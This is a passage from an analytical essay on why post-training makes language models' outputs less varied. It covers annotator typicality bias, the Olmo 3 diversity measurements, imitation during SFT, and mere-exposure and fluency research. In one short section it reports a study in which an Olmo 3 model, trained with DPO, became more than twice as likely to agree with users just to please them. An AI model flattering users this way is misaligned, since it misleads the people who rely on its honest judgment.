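Asking Zephyr for less predictable stories did not work. The stories were less predictable in only 11 of 29 pairs. They became melodramatic, with elements such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, and Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that this may be just what a base model predicts. The instruction resembles the version of verbalized sampling that asks for responses from the tails. However, Zephyr is a small model from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling helped more capable models more.

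The other two methods changed predictability, but both failed the quality rule. In one high-temperature story, a map shows a river, but a line later the river has not existed for centuries. In one of the selected stories, a clock is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next.

The raters judged the more predictable story better in 6 of the 8 pairs and more creative in 6 of the 8. Raters choosing at random would favor the predictable story at least that often about 14% of the time. The sample was also unusual, since the four selected pairs were the ones with the widest gaps and the two researchers were the only raters.

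A few badly broken stories caused the problem. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones, but the median scores were close, at 4 and 3.75. One of the less predictable stories scored 4.5, and the raters chose it as both better and more creative. So unusual stories can be good, but this model didn't produce good ones reliably enough for a fair test.

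This matters for any estimate of α from model-written text. If a preference dataset contains pairs like these, a regression on log-likelihood will show a preference for typical text even if annotators care only about coherence. Stories from a stronger model, or human stories with independent quality ratings, would make a better test.

### One good response and a good set of responses

Even if annotators are right about every pair, training on their choices can make a model's outputs worse as a set. Annotators compare a few responses once and don't see the next hundred answers to the same request, so their choices don't measure whether a joke they preferred would still be welcome the fifth time.

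Suppose the mugging joke is worth 7 points out of 10 and five other coffee jokes are worth 6 each. Model A always tells the mugging joke, while Model B varies among the other five. An annotator who compares one joke from each model should choose Model A's every time.

Users often want more than one joke. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a test of variety in model outputs, assumes that a user asks for another response with a fixed probability, called patience, and gains nothing from a repeat. The test sets patience at 0.8, so the second joke counts 0.8 times as much as the first, the third 0.64 times, and so on. Over five jokes, the weights add up to 3.36. Model B's weighted average is 6. Model A scores 7 for its first joke and 0 for the other four, so its average is 7 / 3.36, or about 2.1.

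With a patience of zero, only the first joke counts and Model A wins by 7 to 6. The two models tie when patience is about one in seven, so Model B is better for a user who wants a second joke more often than that. Real users' patience may differ from 0.8, but in this example the ranking reverses at a much lower value.

Standard training rewards each response separately, with no deduction for repeating an earlier one. A model trained purely to maximize reward therefore always gives the most-liked response, even if people like another almost as much, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) illustrates. A model can also settle on one response when several are correct. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that in training on problems with checkable answers, the reward favors a higher total probability of correct answers but does not determine how that probability is divided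 among them.

Variety also matters across users who each ask only once. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some of whom could get ideas from GPT-4, and another 600 people rate them. Writers who could request up to five ideas got ratings 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than writers without AI. But the stories by writers with access to AI were more similar to each other than those by writers without it.

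*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), a later review of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, found the same pattern more widely. Working with AI raised people's creative performance by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. This shows that ratings of single works can rise while the collection becomes more uniform. The studies concern people writing with AI help, so they don't explain why the models' suggestions were alike.

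Computer scientists have studied a similar conflict in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that when employers all use one algorithm to screen applicants, their decisions can be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for any single employer. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on this loss in a more general version of the model. The best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one employers reach by acting separately. This result applies to employers competing for applicants, and nobody has proved a similar limit for readers of repetitive stories.

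### Bias, taste and quality

A quality judgment is a claim about a response that other people can check, at least roughly, such as that the instructions work, the explanation is clear, or the story doesn't contradict itself. If annotators prefer typical responses for such reasons, a developer should leave that preference in the data. Subtracting a typicality bonus would reward unusual responses for being unusual, and some of them would be faulty.

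Some preferences are matters of taste and involve no mistake, such as enjoying an old pun more than a strange new joke. But tastes differ, and they change with exposure. Astral Codex Ten's essay on AI fiction, *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, describes flashy phrases that impress untrained readers at first but grate once they turn up every few sentences, such as a shadow that unspools from someone's feet or a jar of laughter that shatters. These phrases look original on first reading, so models can become repetitive even when raters are trying to reward originality.

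A developer has no reason to treat annotators' taste as an error, but also little reason to impose it on everyone. About 40 contractors ranked the responses for InstructGPT, and a hundred million users may not share their taste in jokes. The remedy is to represent more people's tastes, or to let users say what they like.

A cognitive bias is an influence that is irrelevant to the question an annotator is answering, and that the annotator would probably reject after noticing it. Princeton CDH's *New research shows everyone prefers human writers, including AI!* (2025) gives a clear example. Meredith Martin and Wouter Haverals asked 556 people which of two texts better captured a particular style. The answers depended on who the participants thought had written each text, even though changing the byline doesn't change how well a text matches a style. Familiarity would be a bias in the same sense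 if annotators believed a claim because it was easy to read, or called a joke original because it came easily to mind.

Typicality bias could be a cognitive bias or a taste, and a positive α doesn't distinguish between them. Developers have the strongest reason to correct it if it is a cognitive bias, because annotators' answers would then be a poor measure of what they were trying to judge.

Repetition can be worth fixing in all of these cases, even when annotators have ranked the responses correctly. A model can still give the mugging joke first to someone who wants a single joke, and give other good jokes to someone who asks again. How much a model should vary its answers depends partly on how often people want another one, which records of single comparisons don't include.

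## The view that diversity is lost mainly at other points in training

Annotators' choices can directly shape a model only when it trains on them, and much of post-training doesn't use them. Developers now build some models without asking anyone to compare two responses. If those models become as repetitive as the rest, annotators' taste may be only a minor cause of sameness. The example answers that models imitate and the training method itself would then be more important causes.

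Olmo 3 allows an unusually direct test because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training.

### Diversity at each stage of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of answers from each of 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. They used 15 tasks, including mathematics, coding, summaries, stories and questions on which people's values differ. For each prompt they drew 16 answers, and a separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Their main score is the average distance between pairs of these lists, so a score of zero means that all 16 answers have the same meaning.

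The versions form three lines that start from one base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer, while those in the Instruct line answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The six models in the third line, RL-Zero, go through only reinforcement learning.

| Line | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
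|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

All figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. Think and Instruct lose about the same amount of diversity overall, but at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the example answers used in training. Think was trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. Reasoning before answering was not responsible, because when they made the Think models answer without it, accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks but diversity didn't recover.

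The 38% loss in the Instruct line is a net figure, because its SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through SFT. Diversity fell from 100 to 38 in the first round of SFT, which used a narrow set of examples. It rose to 62 in the second, which used a broader set and restored about 40% of the lost diversity.

Stories lost most of their diversity during SFT in both lines. The diversity score fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.24 in Think and 0.28 in Instruct, and later training lowered it only to 0.20. By another measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as about 7 completely different ones, compared with 2.6 for the finished models. The stories also improved, and a model judge preferred them to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

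Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no KL penalty (β = 0), so the exact optimum would allow a model to collapse completely. The RL-Zero models still kept most of their variety. Training evidently stopped far short of the optimum, so formulas that describe it, including the one for γ, may overstate how much diversity is lost in practice.

But the RL-Zero models also learned less. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think, and the model judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. They kept part of their variety because they hadn't learned the task well. The fact that they kept 93% of the base model's diversity therefore doesn't show that a developer could turn a base model into a good assistant and lose only 7%.

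### Fewer mistakes and fewer alternatives

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. If training removed only mistakes, the correct answers would stay as varied as before.

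On a test of following precise instructions, about 83% of the loss was also present among the correct answers, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another.

The disappearance of mistakes fits the view that tuned models are less varied because they are better. The loss of variety among correct answers doesn't fit that view, and it can reduce the benefit of sampling several answers. On a set of algebra problems, two of the models each gave the right answer about 49% of the time, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by only 7.

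This method doesn't work for stories, which have no correct answer. Some of the variety lost in stories was probably incoherence, but the study can't measure how much.

### How much human judgment Olmo 3's preference data contain

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's technical report on the models, describes no step in which people choose between responses. For Think's roughly 200,000 pairs, the developers always treated the answer from Qwen3 32B as better than the one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so no person or model judge compared the two texts.

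The Instruct line used about 260,000 pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that 125,000 of them followed the same rule. GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models for another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 covered longer conversations.

The developers deliberately made the quality gaps in the judged pairs wide by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer in each group as the rejected one. The data should therefore contain few of the near-ties in which typicality is supposed to matter most. DPO on these data still removed 23% of the base model's diversity.

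People did influence Olmo 3 in other ways. Chatbot users wrote many of the prompts, and the developers tried out candidate models before choosing among them, almost always preferring those that gave shorter, more direct answers. But a choice between a few finished models reveals much less about taste than thousands of choices between jokes.

Olmo 3's outputs therefore became less diverse even though people did not directly choose between its training responses. This is strong evidence that annotators' choices are not necessary for the loss of diversity, although they could still add to it in models whose developers collect them.

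A defender of the typicality hypothesis can reply that human taste influenced Olmo 3 indirectly. The models that wrote its training examples and judged its preference pairs had themselves been post-trained, probably with some human preference data. If annotators' taste had made GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1 more conventional, a model trained on their outputs would become more conventional too.

Preference pairs can pass on traits that no annotator selected. In the sycophancy study, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model became more than twice as likely during DPO to agree with users just to please them. It did this more often when trained only on pairs built with the Qwen rule than when trained only on the pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

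The reply is plausible but hard to confirm, because a narrow teacher passes on its narrowness whatever caused it. A better test would use teachers trained without any human preference data. If their students narrowed just as much, the narrowing could happen without annotators' taste, even as an indirect influence. Researchers could also use the published data to check whether the base model gives the preferred answers a higher probability than the rejected ones. If it does, training on the pairs could make a model's outputs more typical even if no annotator had shown a taste for typical text.

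### Imitation copies the diversity of the examples

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) argues that SFT narrows a model because the example answers cover fewer subjects than the internet does, and the model learns this limited range along with the manner of answering.

They first compared base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a model judge labeled features such as the main character's name, the location and the genre. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. The tuned versions had also been through preference training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT.

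In experiments with SFT alone, Springer and colleagues varied the training time, the settings and the number of examples. The more closely a model fitted the fine-tuning data, the less diverse its stories became. Adding more examples from the same narrow source reduced diversity further. The link between fit and diversity may explain the pattern with model size, since larger models can fit the examples more closely.

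Their remedy also tests the explanation. It divides writing a response into two steps:

P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

Here z is a plan, such as a topic and a genre. R gives the probability of each plan for prompt x, and Q gives the probability of response y given the plan. Ordinary SFT changes both R and Q to match the examples. Springer and colleagues instead put a short description of each document in front of it during pretraining, so that the model learned to write a description and then a matching text. During SFT, they included descriptions of the example answers but excluded those descriptions from the loss, so the model could learn how to answer without direct pressure to copy the examples' choice of subjects.

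With this change, models lost as little as one-sixth of the diversity they lost with ordinary SFT. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the diversity gap with its base model. This is strong evidence that the narrow subject matter of fine-tuning data caused most of the loss in these experiments, which used no preference data. It doesn't show how much narrow subject matter contributes to the loss in commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their fine-tuning examples.

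*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* seems to contradict this, because it concludes that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. It measures the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all answers. For four coffee jokes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance is 0.30. The study divides the model's chance by the chance for the people or data the model should resemble. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as they do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse.

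The study tested four small instruction-tuned models. On survey questions, three of them started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, so they repeated themselves more than human respondents did. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, and at the low end a model's solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions. The paper also proves that the gap must close as the fit improves:

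|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

C is the chance of a match, p is the distribution of the target answers, and q is the model's distribution. If the KL divergence between p and q is 0.01, C(p) and C(q) can differ by at most 0.1.

The two studies are compatible because they compare the model with different things. Suppose the example answers tell the mugging joke 80% of the time and the other three jokes 10%, 5% and 5% of the time. Two examples then have about a 0.66 chance of matching. A model that imitates them perfectly has a ratio of 1 and counts as well calibrated, but it repeats itself more than twice as often as the base model, whose chance of a match is 0.30. SFT copies the diversity of its examples, which is good when many people wrote them but harmful when two similar models did.

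Human taste could still influence the model through these examples. Contractors who write the answers may prefer conventional ones, and developers may discard odd ones. But this bias would come from how the examples are written and selected, so correcting only the preference data would not remove it.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Neither the typicality hypothesis nor a simple account of imitation easily explains one well-documented case of repetition. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) made a total of 20,000 requests for a story to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute. About 51% of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker".

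These words are not typical of human fiction. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but only 2.7 times in contemporary novels and 4.0 times in the fiction among Olmo 3's web data. If preference training mainly strengthened what a base model already does most often, models should have settled on common names.

Imitation doesn't obviously explain the pattern either. "Elias" appeared 52.7 times per million words in the fiction among Olmo 3's post-training data, still far less often than in the models' own stories. Only about 4% of the post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories, which would leave a small set of safe ones.

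The share of stories with these words was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% among the preferred responses in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This rise could mean that later stages favored such stories, but the prompts also differed between stages. Comparing preferred with rejected responses to the same prompts would be more informative.

Overall word counts may also be the wrong comparison. Many people who ask a chatbot for a story name the characters or the setting, so their requests are weak evidence of how a model answers a bare "Write a story." Lighthouses could be rare in the data as a whole but common in answers to requests with no details. Olmo 3's developers also added instructions and model-written reasoning before post-training began, so the base model doesn't reflect human writing alone. The case therefore weakens the simplest version of the typicality hypothesis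 but doesn't rule out that base models already favor Elias when they get no other guidance.

Removing these particular words might not help much. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that models told to avoid a list of overused names began to overuse others.

### Evidence that preference training narrows more

Other researchers put the largest loss at the preference stage. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity more than SFT did, a result cited in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). The difference appeared in summarization but not in instruction following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Karouzos and colleagues list further disagreements among earlier studies, which attribute narrowing to DPO in stories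 and to SFT in reasoning.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, argues most directly that DPO reduces diversity. Liu sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and measured the share of questions for which all ten were grouped together as similar. For Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B, that share was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

This measure detects only complete collapse. If a model gives eight kinds of answer before SFT and three afterward, it has lost most of its variety, but its score doesn't change. Liu also measured the model's average uncertainty about the next token, which falls gradually as outputs become less varied. It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 during SFT and then to 0.776 during DPO. The drop during DPO was more than twice as large, so for Zephyr the conclusion holds on both measures. It may not apply widely to other models, since only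 0.5% of questions collapsed completely in a finished Tulu 3 model.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the loss of diversity. In Olmo 3's Instruct line, as with Tulu 3's poems, SFT and DPO each removed a similar share of the diversity present when that stage began, with DPO removing 37% of what SFT had left. In the Think line, DPO removed only about 11%. Karouzos and colleagues think that DPO had little left to narrow there, but the two lines also used different preference pairs, so the study can't fully separate these explanations.

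The stage at which a model loses diversity is also weak evidence of whose taste is responsible. Zhang and colleagues attribute losses like the one in Tulu 3's poems at DPO to annotators' taste. But according to *Olmo 3*, a language model judged the responses used to make Tulu 3's preference pairs. A large loss at DPO is therefore compatible with the typicality hypothesis, but it supports the claim about human annotators only if the judge had acquired their taste.

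### Amplification by the training objective

Training that only maximizes reward produces a model that always gives the majority's favorite response, even if annotators' choices are recorded faithfully and the favorite wins by only 51% to 49%. A KL penalty softens this effect, but as Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), it pulls the model toward the starting model's distribution instead of the annotators' actual split. They replace the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y | x), which is larger for responses the model rarely gives, so that the optimal model gives each response in proportion to annotators' preferences. The difference is large in the earlier example, where an α of 0.1 led 56 annotators in 100 to pick the more common of two equally funny jokes, which the starting model told ten times as often as the other.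 With β at 0.1, standard training with the KL penalty makes that joke 100 times as likely as the other. Under their objective, the same biased choices would produce a split of 56 to 44.

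## Whether familiar and easily processed things are liked more

Training can amplify a typicality bias only if annotators have one. Zhang and colleagues expect annotators to have this bias partly because psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, and tend to like things that are easy to process. Both findings have support, within limits, but the experiments behind them were very different from comparing two chatbot answers.

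### Repetition and liking

The mere exposure effect is a rise in liking that comes from repetition alone, without reward or new information. Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, tested it with 12 invented words that 72 people believed were Turkish. Each person saw ten of the words on cards, for about two seconds each time, and said them aloud. Two words came up once, two came up twice, and the others came up 5, 10 or 25 times. People then guessed how good the meaning of each word was, including the two they had never seen, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good).

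Zajonc rotated the words so that each one was frequent for some people and rare for others. All 12 words got better average ratings when people had seen them five or more times than when they had seen them at most twice. The effect also appeared for 11 of 12 Chinese-style characters, which people only looked at, and for 9 of 12 yearbook photographs.

Ratings rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each doubling added about the same amount. In Zhang and colleagues' equation, reward also rises with the logarithm of the text's probability. For single words, probability roughly tracks how often people have met them, so Zajonc's curve gives the typicality term some support. But nobody has read a particular whole 200-word response before, so any familiarity has to come from its words, phrases and ideas.

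The logarithmic relationship may also explain why Amster and Glasman saw no change in ratings when they repeated ordinary English words to people. Zajonc replied that people had probably met such words a thousand times already. Ten more exposures would raise the natural logarithm of the count by only 0.01, compared with 2.3 for going from 1 exposure to 10. By the same reasoning, meeting a stock phrase once more would hardly change how much an annotator likes it. But a phrase met a thousand times could be liked much more than one met ten times, if the logarithmic relationship holds that far.

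Common words also tend to have more pleasant meanings. Zajonc had 100 students pick the more favorable word in each of 154 pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". In 126 pairs, the word that most students picked was also the more common one. A cheerful story could therefore get a higher log-likelihood than a gloomy one partly because its words are more common. An annotator who likes cheerful stories would then appear to like typical ones in a test based on log-likelihood.

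### Where repetition stops helping

Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which psychologists consider moderate. Suppose an experimenter shows half of a set of images repeatedly and the other half only at the end. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means a randomly chosen repeated image is rated higher than a new one about 65% of the time.

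Liking for visual stimuli typically rises with repeated exposure, levels off and then falls, according to a 2017 analysis by Montoya and colleagues of 268 curves from 81 articles. They did not find this pattern for sounds. *Headlines win elections* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 10 presentations reliably increase liking, while 30 or more can reverse the effect for some kinds of stimulus. This decline is another reason to doubt that a single typicality weight, α, can hold at every level of familiarity.

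The point at which repetition starts to reduce liking depends partly on whether people notice the repetition. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) describes an experiment in which liking rose over the first nine exposures. After 27 exposures, liking had risen if the repetition was hard to notice and fallen if it was obvious.

The other items in a session matter too. Bornstein found a moderate effect when people saw many different items mixed together, but no significant effect when they saw a single item repeated. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that repetition increases liking largely because the repeated item stands out from the others. In one of their experiments, people saw some items nine times. They liked these items more when the other items appeared less often, and less when the others appeared more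 often. The number of exposures had no significant effect of its own.

If liking depends on how much an item stands out, typical text has no automatic advantage. In a set of three coffee puns and one strange story, the story stands out. Mrkva and Van Boven also found that making an item stand out pushed people's evaluations further from neutral. An annotator might therefore rate a good strange story higher than it deserves and a bad one lower.

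### How ease turns into liking

Reber and colleagues explain the mere exposure effect through processing fluency, which is how easily a person takes in a stimulus. Repetition makes a stimulus easier to process, and so do symmetry, sharp contrast and a hint about what is coming. In one experiment, people saw pictures after a matching word ("dog" before a dog), a related word ("key" before a lock) or an unrelated word ("snow" before a desk). They liked the pictures most after a matching word and least after an unrelated one. This matters for annotation because ease can raise liking even when the item itself is not repeated.

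In this explanation, ease of processing is mildly pleasant, perhaps because it signals that something is familiar and therefore safe, or that the mind is making progress in recognizing it. Electrodes on people's faces recorded more activity in the smiling muscle when pictures were easy to process. The difference appeared within three seconds, before people gave any rating, and the frowning muscle showed no matching change.

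People then treat this pleasant feeling as a reaction to the object. To test this, researchers repeated the experiment with words and pictures while playing odd background music. They told some participants that the music might affect their feelings about the pictures. These participants no longer preferred the pictures that followed a related word, presumably because they attributed any pleasant feeling to the music. Others, who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, kept the preference. So ease seems to increase liking by producing a pleasant feeling.

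Ease of processing increases liking less when people notice where the ease comes from. Someone who realizes that a picture feels pleasant only because they have seen it 20 times has no reason to take that feeling as a sign that the picture is good.

Expectations can also weaken the effect. Seeing your dentist at an airport produces a stronger feeling of familiarity than seeing them at the dental office, where you expect them. Reber and colleagues think that unexpected ease similarly produces a stronger feeling than expected ease. Annotators probably expect a chatbot's answer to read smoothly, so one more smooth answer may give them little pleasure.

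Several results fit this account badly. If people misattribute ease of processing, repetition should increase liking most when they don't know they have seen an item before. Bornstein's meta-analysis found this pattern, with larger effects for items people did not consciously recognize. But in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, Fox and Burns found no effect for unrecognized items in three experiments. Mrkva and Van Boven cite later research in which the effect was also smaller or absent without awareness. In their own experiments, how much an item stood out explained more of the gain in liking than how easy it was to process.

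*Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* reports six experiments in which repetition increased liking for letters, invented words and abstract images more when people also rehearsed them mentally. The idea that people mistake ease of processing for liking doesn't account for that difference. Repetition probably raises liking in more than one way, and some of these, such as mental rehearsal, have no clear counterpart when an annotator reads a response once.

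### Ease and truth

People use ease of processing to judge much more than beauty. Reber and colleagues list loudness, clarity, duration, familiarity and truth. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) likewise report that people tend to judge a statement true when they can read it fluently. The ways they list in which experimenters have changed fluency include repetition, typeface and rhyme.

Norbert Schwarz, one of Reber's co-authors, argues that what people conclude from ease depends on their informal theories about where it comes from. It probably also depends on the question they are asked. An annotator who finds a response easy to read might take that as a sign of accuracy when rating accuracy, and as a sign of helpfulness when rating helpfulness. Asking for separate scores would not remove the influence, and it could make a single feeling look like two independent merits.

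People are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to process. This also makes it more likely that familiar wording inflated the correctness ratings that Zhang and colleagues used to match responses, at least where annotators couldn't check the facts.

### Experiments with names and sentences

An experiment by Pfister and colleagues is closer to annotation because it used paid online workers and ended in a choice between two options. Participants paged through 40 editions of a made-up newspaper to follow the share prices of five companies, and could earn a 50-cent bonus for picking the best company. Each page also had a headline naming a politician, either Smith or Jones, and one name appeared far more often than the other. Afterward, participants imagined an election and voted for one of the two politicians.

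| Tone of the headlines | Headlines with the frequent name | Voters | Votes for the frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to positive | 95% | 88 | 81.8% |
| Clearly negative | 95% | 89 | 41.6% |
| Balanced | 95% | 144 | 63.2% |
| Balanced | 100% | 143 | 69.2% |

The balanced headlines give the best estimate of the effect of repetition alone, because good news about a politician is itself a reason to vote for them. With negative headlines, the preference disappeared, and the slight tilt toward the rarer name could easily be chance, so repetition evidently doesn't make up for content that people dislike.

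Voters also rated the frequent name as more active and assertive. They may have reasoned that a politician who is always in the news must be doing something, which is a fair guess when they know nothing else. Annotators could similarly reason that common advice is common because it works. This preference would produce a positive α even if annotators didn't misattribute any feeling.

These voters knew no policies or records, so they had almost nothing else to base their choice on. An annotator comparing two sets of router instructions has much more information, so familiarity should matter much less. The election is more like a choice between two coffee jokes of about equal quality, the kind of case where Zhang and colleagues say typicality breaks the tie.

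Evidence on whole sentences suggests a modest effect. In *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction*, over several rounds, people rated how well formed sentences were. Ratings rose early by about half a point on a seven-point scale, then leveled off well short of the maximum. According to the paper, mere exposure is only one possible reason for the leveling off. Participants may also have got into the habit of giving certain types of sentence certain scores.

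In an older experiment reported by Zajonc, Frincke and Johnson asked people to choose the pleasanter of two words that sound the same. People chose the more common word 59% of the time. This preference can't come from differences in sound or effort of pronunciation, but it could come from differences in meaning.

### From the laboratory to annotation

Applying these results to annotators requires inference. Most of the experiments used images, invented words or names, and they created familiarity within a single session, while an annotator's familiarity with a phrase comes from years of reading. Pfister and colleagues point out that current models of mere exposure can't easily account for people encountering a famous politician tens of thousands of times. The same problem applies to phrases such as "once upon a time".

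The effect should be weaker for long responses. The smile response came within three seconds, while reading two long answers takes minutes and gives an annotator many better reasons to choose one. For example, smooth wording shouldn't make up for a missing step. But comparing responses side by side could strengthen the effect, since repetition increased liking most when people saw different items together.

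The ease also comes from a different source. Laboratory experiments often made a picture or statement easier to process through something irrelevant to it, such as a word flashed up beforehand. In annotation, the ease comes mostly from the text itself, and for many requests a text that is easier to process is a better response.

For that reason, a warning about familiarity may work less well for annotators than the warning about music did. Reber and colleagues suspect that people keep trusting a feeling when it comes from a property of the object, such as symmetry or how well it represents its category, though they note that nobody had tested this. An annotator could read the warning, agree with it, and still feel that the joke that reads more easily is funnier.

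The effect is probably stronger when annotators decide quickly, because first impressions then carry more weight. Annotators who are paid per comparison have a reason to work this way. Pfister and colleagues expect mere exposure to matter most for people who give little attention to content. In their first experiment, the preference also appeared among participants who said they had ignored the news items.

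The effect of fatigue is harder to predict. A tired annotator may favor text that feels easy to read, but is also likely to have spent hours reading outputs from the same few models. If repetition affects liking for phrases as it does for images, an annotator might enjoy the familiarity of a lighthouse keeper named Elias in the tenth story but be tired of him by the thirtieth. Preference data could then favor conventional text early in an annotator's shift and disfavor it later. Developers could check this if they recorded the order in which each annotator made comparisons.

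Familiarity should influence annotators more when they are uncertain or when the criteria are vague. An annotator who can't tell which of two poems is better may choose the one that feels slightly easier to read, and the question "Which response is better?" allows that. Ease should have almost no effect on the answer to "Does the code run?", provided the annotator runs the code. Criteria like "accurate" or "well written" fall in between, because they sound specific but annotators can still treat ease as evidence that a response meets them.

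Making annotators explain their choices might reduce the influence of ease of processing without improving the choices. Reber and colleagues describe a study in which people picked a poster to take home. Those who had to explain why they liked a poster enjoyed theirs less afterwards than those who followed their gut preference. Reasons that are easy to put into words may not be the ones that matter for enjoyment, which is a particular worry for jokes and stories.

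These differences suggest that the effect on annotators is well below the laboratory average, but even a much smaller effect could change a model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a split of 65 to 35 corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.62. If the difference were a tenth as large in annotation, annotators would choose the more familiar of two equally good jokes about 51.5 times in 100. A model that originally told the two jokes equally often, if trained to the optimum with a KL coefficient of 0.1, would then tell the more familiar one about 65 times for every 35 times it told the other.

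Experiments of the usual size would miss a preference that small. A researcher would need more than 8,000 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the largest of the four elections had 144 voters. Large preference datasets contain far more than 8,000 comparisons, but in most of them the two responses also differ in quality.

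## Whether people prefer the typical or the moderately new

Zhang and colleagues assume that the more typical a text is, the more people like it. Experiments in which people preferred the most average dot patterns, birds and cars support this assumption. But other researchers have found that people most like things that are moderately new and still recognizable, as the optimal novelty hypothesis predicts. If this hypothesis holds for annotators, training on their choices should steer models away from clichés.

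### Liking for prototypes

Martindale and Moore argued in 1988 that people like a thing more when it strongly activates their mental representation of its category. Prototypes activate it most, so people should like them best. Halberstadt and Rhodes found in their studies that people preferred typical examples of dogs, birds, fish, cars and watches.

In *Prototypes Are Attractive Because They Are Easy on the Mind*, Winkielman, Halberstadt and colleagues (2006) tested whether processing fluency explains this preference. They made two prototypes by placing eight dots at random, then shifted the dots to create patterns at four levels of distortion. In the first experiment, 68 students learned to tell apart the two families of patterns, called "Acks" and "Blubs". The students rated the attractiveness of 120 new patterns, then sorted them by family as fast as they could.

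The students rated patterns closer to the prototypes as more attractive and sorted them faster. The correlation between distortion and attractiveness was −0.37, and it shrank to −0.20 when the researchers held sorting speed constant. In a second experiment, which used a square and a diamond as prototypes, the same adjustment shrank the correlation from −0.80 to −0.62. Ease of processing, as measured by sorting speed, therefore explained part of the preference in both experiments. These correlations use each pattern's average rating across students, which smooths out individual differences in taste, so they probably overstate how well typicality would predict one person's choice.

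A third experiment may help explain how an annotator could find a response familiar without having read it. Twenty-one students viewed 15 distorted versions of a prototype but not the prototype itself. When they then saw the prototype, they liked it more than a prototype whose distorted versions they hadn't seen, and their smiling muscles were more active within the first second. Having seen a particular distorted pattern before made no reliable difference to how much they liked it. A new coffee joke could similarly feel familiar because it resembles many old ones.

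These experiments provide little evidence on whether something can be too typical. The first two left out the exact prototypes, and even in the least distorted patterns, an average of two of the eight dots had moved, so they can't show whether people prefer a perfect square to a slightly imperfect one. Winkielman and colleagues also note that a distorted square may be unattractive because it is a poor square, which would make part of the preference a judgment of quality.

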